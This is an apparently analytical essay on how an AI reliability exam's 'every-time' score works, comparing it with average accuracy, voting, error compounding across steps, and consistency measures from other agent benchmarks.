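If every trial has the same independent chance *p* of being right, a family's score is *p*^16. A fall in accuracy from 100% to 99% lowers the score by 15 points. This formula makes small differences look larger but adds no information, since anyone who knows *p* can calculate *p*^16. Counting mistakes instead of correct answers is a simpler way to make the difference visible. Opus 5.5 failed 8.8% of its trials, about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2%.

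Researchers had reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic, appeared suddenly once models reached a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, such as giving credit only if every digit of an answer was right. With smoother measures, the same models' performance improved gradually with size. The First Exam's scoring could also make gradual progress look sudden. Under the equal-chance formula, raising a model's accuracy from 95% to 98% would raise its every-time score from 44% to 72%.

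The every-time score widens both the gaps between models and the margins of error, so a larger gap does not necessarily separate two models more clearly. If the models' margins are independent, Gemini 4 Neon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon is about as large as its margin of error on both the every-time score and accuracy. But the every-time score does separate GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 more clearly, with a gap 3.4 times its margin of error, compared with 2.2 times on accuracy.

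Average accuracy and the every-time score rank the 18 models almost identically. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places: Gemini 4 Carbon with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon with GPT-6.1 Terra. The models in each pair are at most 1.4 points apart on the every-time score, far less than the margin of error. A reader who only wants to know which model did best could use either measure.

The every-time score is also easier to misread than average accuracy. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. That figure is about right for families, each of which needs 16 correct answers, but on a single question GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong in about one try in 45.

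Rojas also makes two criticisms of the exam itself. One is that rankings can change when providers adjust how much effort their models spend on each answer. The published results support this. If every model ran at low effort, Gemini 4 Neon would come first with 86.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra would come third with 74.3%. The steep formula magnifies such changes, since GPT-6.2 Astra loses 18.1 points on the every-time score but only 2.9 on accuracy.

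The other criticism, which is fair, is that easy questions are a narrow slice of what people ask chatbots to do, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles messy research or long coding tasks. Rojas defends the narrow focus by arguing that people are unlikely to trust a model with complicated problems if it can't reliably solve simple ones. But many people do trust such models with complicated problems, and for good reason, since a model that miscounts mugs may still write excellent code that a programmer can test.

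### When equal accuracy hides a real difference

The every-time score adds information when two models make about the same number of mistakes but spread them differently across questions. In runs that Kelly and colleagues published, Claude Sonnet 5 at its highest effort got 66.6% of its trials right, slightly less than the 68.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort. Yet Sonnet 5 has an every-time score of 32.9% and Haiku 5.5 only 10.9%, a difference well outside the margin of error.

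Most of that difference comes from how the failures are spread across families of prompts. The two runs have similar average chances of getting a prompt right four times out of four, 57.1% for Sonnet 5 and 53.9% for Haiku 5.5. If each model's results on the four prompts of a family were independent, Sonnet 5 would score about 11% and Haiku 5.5 about 8%. Haiku 5.5 does score close to 8%, but Sonnet 5 scores three times the 11% expected. Its failures must be concentrated in certain families, leaving many others that it nearly always gets right. A developer could find out which skills those are and use Sonnet 5 only for them, while Haiku 5.5 at low effort has fewer skills a developer could rely on.

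Rabanser and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the objection that measuring reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tests of AI agents. At equal accuracy, one agent may fail on the same tasks every time, while another fails on different tasks each time. Engineers can identify the first agent's failures and guard against them.

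Their reply is less convincing for the leading models on the First Exam, which already get 96% to 98% of trials right. With so few mistakes, these models have less room to differ in ways that average accuracy doesn't capture. The every-time score is more useful for assessing weaker models and low-effort runs than for deciding which model ranks first.

### How errors add up in automated work

A model that gets each step right 97.8% of the time has about a 64% chance of completing 20 independent steps without a mistake (0.978^20). Kelly and colleagues warn that in longer jobs "a single basic mistake can derail the entire task", and they cite other researchers' finding that models complete far fewer tasks as tasks get longer.

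But 64% may be too low for real work, where most steps should be easier than the exam's questions. With a 0.2% error rate per step, the model would complete 96% of the jobs. The calculation also assumes that nobody catches a mistake. If the model or its user fixes half of the mistakes, the chance of finishing correctly rises from 64% to 80%.

The assumption of independence raises a different problem. A persistent failure happens every time the same question comes up, so running the job again won't help. To see what this changes, compare two invented models that both get 97.8% of trials right. One has a 2.2% chance of slipping on any trial. The other always fails 2.2% of prompts, scattered at random, and never fails the rest:

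| | Random slips | Fixed blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Every-time score | 70% | 91% |
| One job with 20 different steps | 64% | 64% |
| The same job on five days running, with no failures | 11% | 64% |
| One job, with a vote among five answers at each step | 99.8% | 64% |

The two models are equally likely to complete a single job made up of 20 unrelated steps. The kind of error affects only which of these jobs succeed. A model with blind spots will complete 64% of them every time and never complete the other 36%.

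The models perform differently on repeated work. If the job runs once a day for five days, the model with random slips has an 11% chance of completing it every time. That model also does worse when all 20 steps are alike, such as reading the totals from 20 receipts in the same format. It would finish 64% of such jobs without a mistake, while the model with blind spots would finish 97.8%, because that model either can read the format every time or never can.

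The every-time score rewards a model for behaving the same way each time it repeats a task. This consistency is valuable to a company that runs one process every day, because it can test the process in advance and rely on getting the same result later. It is much less useful to someone who gives a model a different job each time.

GPT-6.2 Astra is much closer to the model with blind spots, because almost all of its errors are persistent.

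### What voting can repair

Voting means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. It works well against random errors. In the example, a vote among five answers fails only if at least three are wrong, which cuts the error rate from 2.2% to about 0.01%. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 64% to 99.8%. Voting doesn't help the model with blind spots, because it answers a question in a blind spot wrong all five times.

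The model with blind spots would score 21 points higher on the exam, but a developer who can generate five answers per step and take a vote should choose the other model. The every-time score is therefore a poor guide for anyone who plans to use voting, because it most heavily penalizes the errors that voting removes most easily.

Voting over several answers may not fix even an intermittent failure, because it favors whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model has an 80% chance of getting a question right, a majority of five answers will be right 94% of the time. If it has a 30% chance, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Taking the most common answer can still work at 30% if the wrong answers are all different. But on counting questions the wrong answers probably cluster, since 173 of the 303 counting errors that Kelly and colleagues examined were near misses. If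 a model counts five mugs on most tries and four on the rest, voting will produce five even if there are four.

Voting also costs five times as much and requires answers that software can compare. It therefore works better for a count or a color than for a contract summary, since two good summaries may have no sentence in common.

More reasoning is another possible remedy, but it helps much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its every-time score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the math and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the vision families. Misread images account for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, so extra reasoning helps least with the most common kind of error.

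Asking a second company's model may not help either, since many failures occur on the same prompts across companies. People are a more promising check because they find different things difficult. On the candidate seeds, human solvers were most accurate on vision questions (84%) and least accurate on math and algorithmic ones (76%). On the final seeds, models were most accurate on math and algorithmic questions (98%) and least accurate on vision ones (83%). Only the order is comparable because the seeds differed, but the reversal suggests that a person's time is better spent checking a model's interpretation of images than its arithmetic.

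### Treating all mistakes as equally bad

The every-time rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. A model that names five of six colors correctly gets the same zero for that trial as one that describes a different picture. Claude Fable 5.2 labeled 40% of the failures it reviewed as near misses, in which the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 32%.

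Partial credit would not necessarily be fairer. Being off by one hardly matters when counting mugs, but it matters a great deal when a nurse counts surgical sponges after an operation. A near miss may also be more dangerous than an absurd answer, because the user is less likely to notice it. The harm depends on how someone uses the answer, which is unknown in a general exam.

Tests of agents can do better because testers can define the consequences of an agent's actions. Rabanser and colleagues rate the severity of a rule violation as 0.25 if it is minor, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is severe, such as exposing private data. To get a safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 98%.

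That score has a weakness: an agent that does something severe in 2% of tasks also scores 98%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters. Aviation regulators instead set limits according to the severity of the failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a test with six trials per question is far too small to check a rate that low.

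### Why 16 correct answers and not 4 or 64

Kelly and colleagues give no particular reason for choosing four tries per prompt, but the choice can decide which model comes out ahead. The table compares the two invented models with one that is more accurate but still slips at random:

| Correct answers required per family | Random slips, 97.8% accuracy | Random slips, 99% accuracy | Fixed blind spots, 97.8% accuracy |
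|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (one per prompt) | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| 16 (four per prompt) | 70% | 85% | 91% |
| 64 (16 per prompt) | 24% | 53% | 91% |

With one try per prompt, the 99% model beats the model with blind spots by 5 points. With four tries, it loses by 6, and with 16 it loses by 38. The right number of tries depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a question once should care most about the one-try result, while a company that runs the same check every hour might want a stricter standard than the exam's.

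Kelly and colleagues could use their existing data to publish each model's score for one to six tries per prompt instead of relying on a single number. A score that stayed flat as tries increased would suggest that the model fails the same prompts each time, while a steep drop would suggest random errors. Going up to 16 tries per prompt would take at least 8,704 answers from each model, compared with the 3,264 they collected.

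### How other tests measure consistency

Kelly and colleagues name three earlier tests that measure consistency over repeated runs: τ-bench, τ²-bench and ObviousBench. Barres and colleagues published τ²-bench in 2025 as a successor to τ-bench. In its conversations, the simulated customer can also take actions, such as changing a setting on a phone. The agent has to guide the customer as well as act correctly itself, so its failures are harder to attribute to any single skill than failures on First Exam questions.

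ObviousBench, from July 2026, is closer to the First Exam in subject. Its questions involve counting letters, simple arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks that a careful person can do. In the draft of its website, ObviousBench's *Where obvious tasks still break language models*, the main score measures correctness, and a separate score measures whether the answer followed the required format exactly. A model that puts the right number in an unnecessary sentence loses nothing on the main score. The test grades answers with fixed rules instead of a judge model, which makes the grading repeatable but limits the test to answers that a simple program can check.

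Rabanser and colleagues' method differs most from the First Exam's because it measures consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests of agents, one with 165 general assistant tasks and the other with 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. They calculate an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed.

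Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund. An agent that approves it on three of five runs has a consistency of (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 4%. An agent that approves it every time has a consistency of 100%, and so does one that wrongly refuses it every time, because the measure is meant to show only whether the agent behaves the same way on each run. Accuracy shows whether that behavior is right. The every-time score is zero for both the agent that always refuses and the one that approves three times in five, so it can't distinguish errors that happen on every run from errors that happen only on some.

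Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy and found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. A combined score would probably have obscured this. They suggest that larger models know more ways of solving a task, so their results vary more from run to run. On the First Exam, however, a company's larger models generally have higher every-time scores, partly because they are more accurate.

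They also combined consistency with robustness to faults and rewording, and with how well an agent can predict its own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, this overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. The result depends on their choice of measures and on two fairly small sets of tasks. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Still, the result is better evidence than the First Exam's family gap that consistency and capability can diverge, because a model can't improve its consistency in their test just by getting more tasks right on average.

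Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. This isn't a problem for the First Exam, because a grader can mark each answer right or wrong.

### Which measure suits which decision

The right measure depends mostly on what happens to an answer after the model gives it:

| Situation | Most useful measure |
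|---|---|
| Software can test each answer and ask for another | The chance of at least one correct answer (pass@k) |
| A person reviews every answer | Average accuracy, and how often the model warns of its own mistakes |
| The same work runs repeatedly and nobody checks it | The chance that every answer is correct (pass^k), measured on that work |
| A developer is deciding whether to pay for voting | The share of questions that the model gets right on most tries but not all |
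| A rare mistake could do serious harm | Counts of errors by severity, from far more than six trials |

In two more of the published runs, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort and Gemini 3.6 Flash at low effort both answered correctly on 81.3% of tries, but the better choice between them may depend on whether the answers will be checked. Gemini 3.6 Flash got more prompts right at least once in four tries (90.3% to 85.8%), so it looks better if software can recognize a correct answer. Opus 5 got more prompts right on all four tries (76.8% to 70.5%), so it looks better for work that nobody checks. Both differences are about as large as their margins of error.

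The amount of supervision also determines how high the score needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable for an agent that works alone. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person could review the code before using it. For unattended work, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations require an agent to reach minimum levels of consistency and safety in a trial before deployment.

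An every-time score from the First Exam would be a poor basis for such a minimum. Naming colors and sorting lists make up a fixed share of the result, whatever the agent's job is. A company that wants a model to process invoices would learn more by collecting 50 of its own invoices, including some awkward ones, and running the model on each 20 times.
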